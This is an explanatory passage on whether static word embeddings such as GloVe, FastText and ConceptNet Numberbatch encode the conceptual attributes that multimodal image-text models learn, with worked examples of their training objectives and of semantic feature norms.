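# Do GloVe, FastText and ConceptNet Numberbatch capture the conceptual knowledge that multimodal models learn from images?

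## Word vectors, image encoders and what counts as knowing a concept

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. GloVe, FastText and ConceptNet Numberbatch are three widely used collections of word vectors from the 2010s. Each gives a word a single vector, often of 300 numbers, and none uses images. Multimodal models learn from images together with text, usually photographs and their captions.

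People know many facts about ordinary things, such as that a lemon is yellow, tastes sour and is a fruit. Some of this knowledge can be recovered from word vectors, and some from models that learned from images. It is less obvious whether both contain the same knowledge. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) applies the same test of such facts to both kinds of model and is the most direct comparison of the two.

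### From word counts to vectors

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The linguist J. R. Firth popularised the idea in the 1950s by remarking that a word is characterised by the company it keeps. Readers infer meanings from context all the time. Someone who has never come across the word "yuzu" but reads about a cook squeezing yuzu over fish and grating its peel will guess, without seeing a picture, that a yuzu is something like a lemon.

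A program can make the same guess by counting. Suppose it goes through a small pile of text and counts how often three words turn up near "juice" and how often near "nail":

| Word | Near "juice" | Near "nail" |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 8 | 1 |
| lime | 4 | 1 |
| hammer | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a vector in two dimensions, an arrow that one could draw on graph paper. The arrows for lemon and lime point in nearly the same direction and the arrow for hammer points elsewhere. Cosine similarity puts a number on this. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

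cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine for lemon and lime is (8×4 + 1×1) / (√65 × √17), or about 0.99. For lemon and hammer it is 0.26, and for lime and hammer 0.38. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Trained vectors can contain negative numbers, so their cosines can go down to −1. Dividing by the lengths matters because lime is rarer than lemon in this text, so its counts are smaller even though its direction is almost the same.

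Real systems use far more text and context words than the toy table, and they compress the result into a few hundred numbers. The resulting dimensions have no names, unlike the columns of the toy table, and *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) counts this lack of interpretable dimensions among the drawbacks of word embeddings. A GloVe vector has no dimension labelled "yellow". If it encodes the colour of lemons, that information is spread over many numbers.

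### Four kinds of model

GloVe, FastText and Numberbatch are static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "lime" therefore blends its meanings as a fruit, a shade of green and a white powder that builders mix into mortar. A contextual language model, such as Gemma or DeBERTa, uses the surrounding sentence to compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so "lime" has different vectors in a sentence about cocktails and a sentence about mortar.

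An image encoder similarly turns a picture's pixels into a vector. It counts as vision-only if its builders trained it without captions. Oneata and colleagues include several vision-only encoders. ViT-MAE trains by filling in blanked-out patches of images, and DINOv2 trained on 142 million images without labels. Max ViT is a less pure case because it trains by sorting photographs into object classes that people drew up, though it receives no sentences.

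A multimodal encoder trains on images together with text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn together by matching images to captions. Each training step turns a batch of N images and their N captions into vectors and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Only N of the resulting N × N scores belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of true pairs and lower the rest.

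The penalty that drives the adjustment for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, and τ, the "temperature", controls how much small differences in score count. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total for all the captions in the batch. Suppose a photograph of a lemon is compared with three captions, and the scores after division by τ are 3 for the right one and 1 and 0 for the others. The right caption's share is 84% and the penalty is small, 0.17. If a caption about a tennis ball had scored 3 and the right caption 1, the right caption's share would be 11% and the penalty 2.17. The same kind of penalty is also calculated for each caption against the images. SigLIP, a later model on similar lines, instead scores each image–caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

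No step in CLIP's training explicitly teaches that lemons are sour. But captions about lemonade and cocktails accompany photographs of lemons, and the image encoder can match the two only by responding to whatever in the pixels goes with those words. Its vectors are therefore partly a product of language, even when a researcher later gives it only images, so a high score for the image encoder doesn't measure vision alone. Images also help shape the text encoder's vectors.

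### Describing a concept by its attributes

Cosine similarity is a coarse measure of what a model has learned. Lemon and lime could score 0.99 because both are sour, because both are fruit, or because bartenders slice both. Oneata and colleagues raise this objection to the common practice of comparing a model's cosines with human ratings of word similarity, and they test for single attributes instead.

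An attribute, or semantic feature in the language of psychology, is a property that a concept has or lacks. A concept is then roughly the collection of its attributes. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary for researchers from several disciplines, adopts this view in a definition that 98% of respondents endorsed. The definition allows for weights too, since having wings matters more to being a bird than being pretty does. A lemon might look like this:

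| Type of attribute | Example for lemon | What the type covers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | is yellow | colour, parts and surface, movement |
| Taste | tastes sour | flavour |
| Functional | is used for making lemonade | how people use or handle the thing |
| Taxonomic | is a fruit | the broader class it belongs to |
| Encyclopedic | grows on trees | whatever is neither perceptual nor functional |

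The descriptions of the functional and encyclopedic types follow *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities* (Dilkina and Lambon Ralph, 2013), which uses nine types, seven of them perceptual. "Encyclopedic" is plainly a category for attributes that don't fit the other types. The nine types don't include taxonomic attributes. Many psychologists exclude these because "is a fruit" names a class more than it describes a lemon, but Oneata and colleagues include them.

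Researchers decide which attributes a concept has by asking people. The resulting lists are called semantic feature norms, and the practice goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s. The most widely used set, published by Ken McRae and colleagues in 2005, covers 541 concepts. *Salient semantics* (Reuter, 2024) reproduces the instructions. Participants were asked to write down how a thing looks, sounds, smells, feels or tastes, what it is made of, what it is for and where it comes from. They were also given a worked example for "duck", which included "is a bird", "waddles" and "is edible".

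The raw answers need a lot of tidying. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, showed each concept to 30 people. For "turtle", 23 responses mentioned a shell, ten said it was a reptile, eight said it was green, and one said it was cold-blooded. Software and then human editors split compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". They also merged synonyms, so that for "apple", "is delicious" and "is yummy" both became "is tasty", according to the CSLB's *Property Norms*.

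The result is again a vector for each concept, but now every column has a label. Cosine similarity works as before. *A Computational Model to Disentangle Semantic Information Embedded in Word Association Norms* (2008) gives the example of a banjo and an accordion, whose cosine is close to 1 because they share so many attributes as musical instruments, while the cosine between a banjo and a spider is close to 0.

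Norms are a decent measure but not a neutral one, because people list what strikes them, which is not always what is true. Reuter points out that hardly anyone would list "has a kidney" for humans, though all humans are supposed to have one, while people readily think of "attacks humans" for sharks, which hardly ever do. Oneata and colleagues found that the McRae norms list teeth for tigers but not for cats. Such omissions introduce errors, because a table that marks attributes only as present or absent has no entry for "nobody mentioned it". Dilkina and Lambon Ralph observe that a data set that fails to record a dog's neck in effect records that dogs have no neck. Norms also favour attributes that are easy to put into words, which may give an advantage to models that learned from words.

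### The dispute over grounding

Grounding is the connection between a word and what people see, touch, taste or do when they deal with the thing it names. Researchers disagree about how much a model loses without it.

One view is that the loss is fundamental, because a word vector relates words only to other words. "Lemon" leads to "yellow", "yellow" to "canary" and "canary" to "cage", but the chain never reaches the colour itself. Psychology gives this view some support. Dilkina and Lambon Ralph write that, in all contemporary theories of semantic memory, concepts form from experience through several senses, and they review brain imaging consistent with this. Naming the colour of a pictured object activates a different region from naming the action that goes with it. Pictures of appetising food activate areas linked to taste and smell, even when the task is only to judge whether two pictures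 are the same. However, these findings are about people who have perceived the things in question, so they leave open whether a learner without perception could acquire the same facts in another way.

The opposing view starts from the fact that what writers perceive affects what they write. Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) make this testable in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* with the "Appearance Hypothesis" that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. If they are right, text alone contains usable evidence about how things look.

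Blind people are the obvious human test of what people can learn about concepts without sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind and sighted adults gave almost indistinguishable similarity judgements for words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Their brain responses match less closely. In blind adults, the neural response to "rainbow" differs from the response to an abstract word like "freedom", but also from the response to "rain", which they can feel.

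That is impressive evidence for what language can convey, but blind adults differ greatly from word vectors because they can handle lemons, smell them and talk to other people about them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* considers whether touch stands in for sight, and notes that it cannot do so for some things, such as animals that nobody can handle. Language is a likely source of what blind people know about these. The same study cites evidence that word co-occurrence predicts which of the senses a word is associated with, but only coarsely.

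Many researchers take a position between the two camps. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*, think it likely that linguistic, motor and perceptual experience all help to organise what people know, which makes the dispute about how much each contributes. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, point out that when a text-trained model lacks some piece of perceptual structure, the information may be missing from the text, or the training method may fail to extract it. Only missing information would count against learning from text as such.

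A comparison with image encoders cannot settle all of this, because an image encoder is a poor stand-in for a perceiving person. It receives only pixels. Like GloVe, it has no taste input, so both have to rely on indirect signs that a lemon is sour.

### Three senses of "the same knowledge"

Oneata and colleagues ask whether a chair "as seen by a vision encoder" is similar to a chair as a language model encodes it. "Similar" can mean at least three things here, and they are easy to confuse.

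A researcher can compare word vectors with image encoders by testing both on a long list of attributes and averaging the scores, but two representations with equal averages can capture different attributes. For example, on a test with four attributes, the word vectors might get "is edible" and "grows on trees" right while the image encoder gets "is yellow" and "is round" right. Both would score 50% without getting any of the same attributes right.

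Finding out whether the models succeed on the same attributes requires comparing them attribute by attribute, because their average scores don't show this. One model could score lower than another on every attribute and still do best and worst on the same ones.

Models can also be compared by how they arrange concepts, meaning which concepts are neighbours and which are far apart, rather than by the attributes they capture. Vectors from different models are not directly comparable, since they may not even have the same number of entries. In a study of colour words, Abdou and colleagues therefore compare similarities instead of vectors. They take the 18 most common colour terms, which make 153 pairs, and compute the similarity of each pair twice, once from the text-derived vectors and once from a colour space in which distance tracks the difference that people perceive. Then they check how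 closely the two sets of similarities agree on the order of the pairs.

In the toy example above, the pairs from most to least similar are lemon–lime, lime–hammer and lemon–hammer. An image encoder with cosines of 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20 for those pairs would rank them in the same order, although every number is different. Adding a tennis ball could end the agreement, because an encoder that responds strongly to colour and shape might place the lemon closer to the ball than to the lime. A test for "is a fruit" could still succeed in both spaces, because it needs only one direction that separates fruits from everything else, however the rest of the space is laid out.

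## How GloVe and FastText turn running text into attributes

GloVe and FastText find such directions from the words that occur near one another in text, without a dictionary, a grammar or a list of attributes. GloVe counts word pairs across the whole text and then fits vectors to the counts. FastText makes predictions as it goes through the text, correcting its vectors along the way, and can also use the spelling of a word.

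### Counting neighbours

GloVe, short for Global Vectors (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), first goes through a large text and counts, for each word, how often every other word appears within ten places to its left or right. An appearance d places away adds 1/d to the count for that pair, since distant words usually have less to do with each other. In "The cook squeezed a ripe yellow lemon over the fish", the count for "lemon" and "yellow" goes up by 1, "lemon" and "ripe" by 1/2, "lemon" and "fish" by 1/3, and "lemon" and "squeezed" by 1/4.

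The totals fill a table X, in which X_ij is the total for word j near word i. If X_i is the sum of the whole row for word i, then

P(j | i) = X_ij / X_i

is the share of word i's neighbours that are word j. A vocabulary of 400,000 words makes a table of 160 billion cells. Between 75% and 95% of the cells in such tables are empty, because most pairs of words never occur near each other. The table records what people write about lemons, which differs from what is true of lemons because writers often leave out the obvious (reporting bias).

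### Ice and steam

Raw counts are hard to interpret because common words dominate them. Pennington and colleagues illustrate this with "ice" and "steam", using a text of 6 billion tokens. (A token is one word or punctuation mark in running text.) Here are their probabilities, converted to neighbours per million:

| Context word | Near "ice" | Near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 190 | 22 | 8.9 |
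| gas | 66 | 780 | 0.085 |
| water | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 17 | 18 | 0.96 |

The largest number in the "ice" column belongs to "water", which is no help in telling ice from steam. The ratios are more useful. "Water" has to do with both words and "fashion" with neither, and both have ratios close to 1. "Solid" is far above 1 and "gas" far below it. (The ratios differ slightly from what the columns give because the columns are rounded.)

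Logarithms turn these ratios into something that vectors can represent, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms. Suppose each word i has a vector v_i, each context word k has a vector ṽ_k, and the dot product of the two (multiply entry by entry, then add up) equals log P(k | i). Then

(v_ice − v_steam) · ṽ_k = log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 2.19 for "solid", −2.47 for "gas", 0.31 for "water" and −0.04 for "fashion". So the difference between the two word vectors points toward "solid" and away from "gas", and has little to do with "water" or "fashion", which means it roughly represents being solid rather than gaseous.

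Pennington and colleagues reach this formula by narrowing down the options. They begin with an unspecified function that takes three vectors and returns the ratio. They require it to depend on the difference between the two word vectors, since subtraction is the natural way to compare vectors, and to use a dot product, which yields a single number without mixing up the dimensions. They also require words and context words to be interchangeable, because whenever "solid" is near "ice", "ice" is near "solid". An exponential function meets these conditions, and it gives

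v_i · ṽ_k = log P(k | i) = log X_ik − log X_i

The term log X_i spoils the symmetry, but it is the same for every context word, so a single number b_i can replace it. Adding a matching number b̃_k for the context word leaves

v_i · ṽ_k + b_i + b̃_k = log X_ik

### The GloVe objective

No set of vectors can satisfy this equation for every pair, since a few hundred numbers per word have to account for a far larger table. GloVe therefore looks for the vectors with the smallest total error:

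J = Σ_ij f(X_ij) (v_i · ṽ_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

The symbols are:

- J is the total error, and Σ_ij adds up the errors for all pairs of words in the vocabulary.
- X_ij is the distance-weighted count of word j near word i.
- v_i is the vector of word i, and ṽ_j is the vector that word j has when it serves as context.
- b_i and b̃_j are the "biases", one number per word, which mostly absorb how common the words are.
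- f(X_ij) is a weight that determines how much an error on this pair matters.

GloVe weights each word pair by (x/100)^(3/4) when its co-occurrence count x is below 100, and by 1 otherwise. Counts of 1, 10 and 50 get weights of about 0.03, 0.18 and 0.59. Pairs that occur together only once or twice get little weight because they may be accidental, and the cap keeps pairs containing "the" or "and" from dominating. Pennington and colleagues chose the power 3/4 because it worked somewhat better than a linear weight, and they offer no theoretical reason for it.

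Suppose the count for "lemon" and "yellow" is 50, which has a logarithm of 3.91. If the dot product is 2.5 and the biases are 0.6 and 0.4, the left-hand side is 3.5. The error is −0.41, its square is 0.17, and after weighting the pair adds 0.10 to J. Training would then adjust the two vectors to raise their dot product. The program starts from random vectors and makes such adjustments for each filled cell in turn, going over the table 100 times for 300-dimensional vectors. At the end every word has two vectors, one as a word and one as context, and the published vector is their sum.

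GloVe gives empty cells a weight of zero, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero, so it doesn't learn directly from the absence of a word pair. If "feathers" never occurs near "lemon", that pair adds nothing to J, and only the words that do occur near "lemon" separate its vector from those of birds.

### From one pair of words to an attribute

The difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" represents an attribute only if the same difference recurs between other pairs of words. Stanford NLP, the research group that distributes GloVe, gives the example of man − woman, king − queen and brother − sister, which should be roughly equal. For the co-occurrence counts to produce this, replacing a male word with its female counterpart must change the probabilities of the surrounding words by roughly the same factors, whether the pair refers to royalty or siblings.

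*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. It treats a word as a list of attributes, as psychologists do, and assumes that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the others. For example, being yellow might make "golden" four times as likely to appear nearby, whether the word names a fruit or a bird. Independent effects multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a word's vector is a fixed starting point plus one fixed step for each attribute. The vectors for "lemon" and "canary" include the same "yellow" step, although the rest of their vectors differ.

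In this model the result is exact if the program fits logarithms of the counts (after dividing out how common each word is). If it fits the raw ratios, the result holds nearly perfectly only when the attributes have weak effects of similar strength and the vectors have few dimensions. Logarithms also did better when Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies. This supports GloVe's choice of log X_ij.

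The theory also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete the direct co-occurrences of the word pairs involved, such as "king" with "queen". The information is spread over many other context words. By the same reasoning, the vectors for "lemon" and "canary" can share a "yellow" step even if no text mentions the two together, as long as both words appear with some of the same context words.

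The weak point is the assumption that attributes are independent. Real attributes are correlated. For example, most things that grow on trees and taste sweet are fruit. If two attributes almost always occur together, the counts contain little information for separating their steps.

Analogy tests are also only indirect evidence of what the vectors encode about objects such as lemons and hammers. GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens score 75% on the standard analogy test and 82% on its "semantic" questions. But those semantic questions are typically about people or places, such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The scores show that the vectors contain consistent directions, but not that any of these directions represents an attribute such as "is yellow".

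GloVe compresses a table of counts, which need not come from text. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, ran it on counts of which labelled objects appear together in photographs. The resulting vectors reflect which things share a scene, as a knife and a kitchen might. The usual GloVe vectors are a product of language only because their counts come from text.

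### FastText learns by predicting

Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues at Facebook's AI research group built FastText on skip-gram, a method that predicts the surrounding words from a given word, in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016). They also used negative sampling, a shortcut from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). The program classifies individual words as neighbours or non-neighbours instead of choosing the right neighbour from the entire vocabulary.

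For a word w and a true neighbour c, the program also draws a few random words n and computes the penalty

log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ_n log(1 + e^(s(w, n)))

Here s(w, c), the score of the pair, is the dot product of the vector of w and the context vector of c. The first term is small when the true neighbour has a high score, and the second is small when the random words have low scores. For example, suppose "lemon" has the true neighbour "yellow", with a score of 2, and, for simplicity, only one random word, "parliament", with a score of −1. The penalty is then 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. If the scores were swapped, it would be 1.31 + 2.13 = 3.44, and training would change the vectors considerably. Bojanowski and colleagues use five random words for each true neighbour and a window of up to five words on each side.

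Pennington and colleagues show that this method is closely related to GloVe. Grouping the terms of the exact skip-gram objective, without the shortcut, by word pair turns it into a sum over the cells of X. Both methods therefore draw on the same co-occurrence statistics, and GloVe and FastText unsurprisingly score about one point apart on the attribute test of Oneata and colleagues. One difference is that FastText also gets some evidence from the absence of co-occurrence, because its random words push down the scores of pairs such as "lemon" and "parliament".

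### Adding up the pieces of a word

The real novelty in FastText is how it builds the vector of a word. GloVe treats "blackbird" and "bird" as unrelated symbols, and only their contexts can bring them together. FastText cuts each word into overlapping strings of three to six characters, called character n-grams, after marking the beginning and end of the word with angle brackets. "Blackbird" has 30 of them:

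| Length | Character n-grams of "blackbird" |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<bl` `bla` `lac` `ack` `ckb` `kbi` `bir` `ird` `rd>` |
| 4 | `<bla` `blac` `lack` `ackb` `ckbi` `kbir` `bird` `ird>` |
| 5 | `<blac` `black` `lackb` `ackbi` `ckbir` `kbird` `bird>` |
| 6 | `<black` `blackb` `lackbi` `ackbir` `ckbird` `kbird>` |

The program adds the whole word, `<blackbird>`, as a 31st piece. Every piece g has its own vector z_g, and the vector of the word is their sum:

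v_w = Σ_g z_g

To save memory, the program sorts the n-grams into 2 million slots, and n-grams that land in the same slot share a vector.

The list contains the informative strings `black` and `bird>`, but also `lack`, which has nothing to do with blackbirds. The program has no information about where the meaningful parts begin and end. It can only learn, over many words, which strings help to predict the surrounding text.

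### When spelling helps

Spelling is most useful for rare words. "Cloudberry" is much rarer than "strawberry", so a program that relies on context alone has few examples to learn from. FastText can also use the ending, because all words in "-berry" share ten n-grams, from `ber` to `berry>`. The vectors for those n-grams already reflect what people write about strawberries, blueberries and cranberries, so FastText can represent a cloudberry as something edible even when few sentences in its training text mention one.

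Shared substrings can also help FastText with rare names. Stanford NLP's list of the words closest to "frog" in GloVe includes the scientific names "leptodactylidae" and "eleutherodactylus". GloVe can place each name near "frog" only if it appears often enough in the training text. In FastText, text about one name also helps with the other because both contain the string `dactyl`, although that string is not specific to frogs and also appears in "pterodactyl".

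Bojanowski and colleagues confirmed in experiments that n-grams help with rare words. When they added n-grams to skip-gram, the correlation between cosine similarities and human similarity ratings rose from 43 to 47 (out of 100) on a set of rare English words, but fell from 72 to 71 on a set of common words. N-grams also help when there is little training text. Vectors trained with n-grams on 1% of Wikipedia reached 45 on the rare words, while vectors trained without n-grams on all of Wikipedia reached 43.

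Compounds gain the most in languages that write them as one word. In German, "Tischtennis" (table tennis) contains "Tennis", and on one set of German words the correlation rose from 61 to 70. Bojanowski and colleagues also show hand-picked neighbours. The words closest to "tiling" are "tile" and "flooring" with n-grams, and "bookcases" and "built-ins" without them.

### When spelling misleads

"Butterfly" also has 30 n-grams, and 14 of them occur in "butter". It shares three with "fly" and none with "moth". If only spelling mattered, "butterfly" would be more similar to "butter" than to "moth". Even "cloudberry", which shares ten n-grams with the names of other berries, shares another ten with "cloud".

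Training corrects much of this for common words. The pieces of "butterfly" have to add up to a vector that predicts "wings" and "garden", and the piece for the whole word can cancel whatever `butter` contributes. The program has fewer chances to correct the error for a rare word such as "butterwort", a plant that traps insects, and none for a word missing from the training text. So the risk is greatest for rare and unseen words, which n-grams are supposed to help.

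Bojanowski and colleagues ranked a word's n-grams by removing each one and measuring how far the word's vector turned. For "starfish", the top three were `fish`, `fish>` and `star`. They present this as a success because the n-grams match the parts of the compound, but it is less useful for inferring attributes, since a starfish isn't a fish and has no fins. `chy` was among the top three for both "anarchy" and "monarchy", which mean nearly opposite things.

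In analogy tests, FastText's character n-grams raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 70% to 75% in English and from 45% to 56% in German. On analogies about meaning, accuracy barely changed in English (78.5% to 77.8%) but fell in German from 66.5% to 62.3%. Shared spelling is good evidence that two words are forms of the same word, but not that the things they name have the same attributes.

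### The files that people actually use

Most researchers download these vectors rather than train their own, and several quite different files are called FastText. The main English ones come from Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*. Their program predicts a word from its context instead of the context from the word. It averages the context vectors to fill in a blank such as "a ripe yellow ___ over the fish". The researchers also removed duplicate sentences, merged phrases such as "New York" into single tokens, and gave each position in the window its own weights.

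The n-grams are optional in this version, and they enter the sum differently:

v_w + (1/|N|) Σ_n x_n

Here v_w is a vector for the whole word, N is the set of its n-grams, and x_n is the vector of one n-gram. The whole word now has the same weight as the average of its n-grams, whereas before it was one piece among 31. That may reduce the problem with words like "butterfly", although training can still make the n-gram vectors large. Adding n-grams raised Mikolov and colleagues' best analogy score only from 87% to 88.5%.

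The download pages, fastText's *English word vectors* and the GloVe page of Stanford NLP, list these files among others:

| Vectors | Training text | Tokens | Vocabulary | N-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe 6B | Wikipedia, newswire | 6 billion | 400,000 | no |
| GloVe 42B | Common Crawl | 42 billion | 1.9 million | no |
| GloVe 840B | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 2.2 million | no |
| FastText wiki-news | Wikipedia, web pages, news | 16 billion | 1 million | no |
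| FastText wiki-news-subword | the same | 16 billion | 1 million | yes |
| FastText crawl | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million | no |
| FastText crawl-subword | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million | yes |

Oneata and colleagues say that GloVe and FastText were both trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That figure is right for GloVe but looks like a slip for FastText, because it matches none of the English FastText files. FastText's own figure is 600 billion, and Mikolov and colleagues give 630 billion words after removing duplicates.

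The amount of training text probably makes little difference to the results. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on two collections of text, one of 11.9 billion tokens from Wikipedia and newswire and one of 220 billion from web pages, Reddit and books. The vectors from the larger collection did slightly worse on the main analogy test (70.8% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, where their correlation with human ratings was 0.27 against 0.34. More tokens evidently don't guarantee better vectors, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the collections also contain different kinds of text.

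The choice between the files with and without n-grams could matter more for individual words. Oneata and colleagues describe FastText as combining the n-grams within a word, which is true only of the subword files. In the plain crawl file, the vector for "butterfly" doesn't use the n-grams it shares with "butter". Even a subword file in FastText's text format lists only finished vectors, one word per line, so it can't be used to build vectors for unlisted words.

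Older and multilingual FastText vectors were trained in other ways. The *Wiki word vectors* cover 294 languages and use the original skip-gram method with Wikipedia alone. The *Word vectors for 157 languages* use a method that predicts words from context, with only five-character n-grams. A result for "FastText" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the file. For GloVe, Carlson and colleagues, who include one of its inventors, concede that the 2014 release didn't carefully document which versions of the data the team used or how it prepared them.

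### One vector for every "bat"

The single vector for "bat" blends unrelated meanings, as the one for "lime" does, because the counts behind it combine those for the animal and those for the wooden club. Suppose "wings" makes up 1 in 100 of the animal's neighbours and 1 in 10,000 of the club's, and one in five mentions of "bat" means the animal. Then "wings" makes up about 1 in 480 of the neighbours of "bat", which is only about a fifth of the animal's rate but still 21 times the club's.

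The vector for "bat" therefore keeps the rarer meaning too, and describes something that has wings and that players swing at a ball. If a data set includes both kinds of bat, they get the same vector, so a test for "has wings" must be wrong about one of them. An image encoder has an easier task, because photographs of the animal look nothing like photographs of the club. Oneata and colleagues accept this limitation for all three collections of word vectors. They also average the vectors of multi-word names, so the vector for "tennis ball" lies halfway between those for "tennis" and "ball".

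Capital letters help distinguish a word's meanings in a few cases. GloVe 840B keeps them, so "Turkey" and "turkey" have separate vectors. A more general remedy is to give each word several vectors, each of which can take on a different meaning, as Athiwaratkun, Wilson and Anandkumar (2018) did in Probabilistic FastText.

### Lost order and unlabelled links

"Cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats" add exactly the same numbers to GloVe's table, because the distances between the words are the same, so the table doesn't record which animal does the chasing. It also treats a denial much like the claim it denies. "A whale is a fish" adds 1/3 to the count for "whale" and "fish", because the two nouns are three places apart. In "a whale is not a fish" they are four places apart, so the sentence adds 1/4 and still pulls "whale" towards "fish" almost as strongly.

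Training can use some information about word order. Pennington and colleagues found that a GloVe window extending only to the left improved performance on grammatical analogies. Mikolov and colleagues weight words differently depending on their position in the window. But these methods only shape the contexts used in training, and the finished vector still has no place to store a statement such as "cats chase mice, not the reverse".

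The most serious loss for attributes is that the counts don't record how two words are related. "Lemon" occurs near "yellow" because lemons are yellow, near "tree" because they grow on trees, near "squeeze" because cooks squeeze them, and near "lime" because recipes use either. People would put these in four different columns of a feature list, but the table X contains only four numbers of the same kind.

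The wider pattern of contexts can make up for some of this. "Yellow" also occurs near canaries and daffodils, and "squeeze" near oranges and sponges, so the two words move the vector for "lemon" in different directions. But this works only where enough other words show the same pattern, and the vector never explicitly records that yellow is a lemon's colour rather than, say, its use. The same is true of the GloVe vectors that go into Numberbatch, before retrofitting adjusts them with links from a knowledge graph.

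## How Numberbatch adds a knowledge graph to word vectors

A knowledge graph records how two words are related, which GloVe's table of counts does not. Its nodes are words or phrases, and each edge between two nodes has a label for the kind of relation, such as "is a" or "is used for". ConceptNet Numberbatch, which the text-analysis company Luminoso released in 2016, combines a knowledge graph called ConceptNet with two sets of vectors learned from text, GloVe and word2vec. Google trained the word2vec vectors on 100 billion words of news with the skip-gram method that FastText later adopted.

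### What ConceptNet contains

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, an online project where volunteers wrote sentences stating things that everyone knows. Asking people directly is a way to avoid reporting bias. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) describes an early version that a program generated from 700,000 of these sentences, written by over 14,000 contributors.

The version behind Numberbatch is much larger. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, put it at over 8 million nodes and over 21 million edges. About 1.5 million of the nodes are English, and 83 languages have at least 10,000 each. An edge is a triple such as (dog, HasA, tail), with a weight attached. There are 36 core relations, and several of them resemble the types of attribute in feature norms (the lemon and bottle edges are made up for illustration):

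| Relation | Example | Similar type of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HasProperty | (lemon, HasProperty, yellow) | visual, taste |
| HasA | (dog, HasA, tail) | visual |
| MadeOf | (bottle, MadeOf, glass) | visual |
| UsedFor | (net, UsedFor, catching fish) | functional |
| IsA | (lemon, IsA, fruit) | taxonomic |

Most edges, however, are of other kinds. The online dictionary Wiktionary supplies 18.1 million of them, including many synonyms, translations and word forms. Other sources are WordNet (a database in which experts grouped words by synonym and broader class), the OpenCyc hierarchy of concepts, a Japanese dictionary, fact boxes from Wikipedia, and online games that collect facts from their players. Speer and colleagues credit the volunteers and the games with much of ConceptNet's character, because these sources supply relations like UsedFor and PartOf.

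ConceptNet's list of attributes for an object can be very short. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, give its properties for a few everyday things. A banana is yellow and good to eat, an airplane is good for quickly travelling long distances, and a lion is a feline, with no mention of a mane, roar or teeth.

The graph doesn't solve the problem of words with several meanings either. A node usually stands for a word in all its senses, so the metal lead shares a node with everything else called "lead".

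### Vectors from the graph alone

Speer and colleagues also made a set of vectors, ConceptNet-PPMI, that uses no running text at all. They treat the graph as if it were a text in which a term's neighbours are the nodes it has edges to. They first drop terms with fewer than three edges. Then they fill a table in which x_ij is the total weight of the edges between terms i and j, and convert each cell to its pointwise mutual information:

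PMI(i, j) = log [ x_ij T / (x_i x_j) ]

Here x_i and x_j are the totals for the two terms and T is the total of the whole table. The fraction compares the actual connection with what chance would produce, given how well connected the two terms are. If "lemon" has a total of 20, "yellow" 500, the table 1,000,000 and the edge between the two words 2, the connection is 200 times stronger than chance and its PMI is 5.3. Negative values become zero, which is what the first P, for "positive", refers to. (The actual calculation also smooths the totals slightly.)

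Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) then compresses the table to 300 numbers per term by keeping the 300 directions that preserve the most variation in the table. "Lemon" and "canary" get similar vectors to the extent that they share neighbours, as in GloVe, except that the neighbours come from the graph.

ConceptNet-PPMI, the set of vectors built only from the graph, is easy to confuse with Numberbatch. Oneata and colleagues' table of tested models lists Numberbatch's training data as ConceptNet and its objective as PPMI, which better describes ConceptNet-PPMI. They correctly add in the text that Numberbatch also uses GloVe and word2vec. In the build that Speer and colleagues describe, the graph is added to Numberbatch by retrofitting rather than through PPMI.

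### Retrofitting

Retrofitting takes finished word vectors and moves words closer together if a graph links them. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, look for the new vectors that minimise

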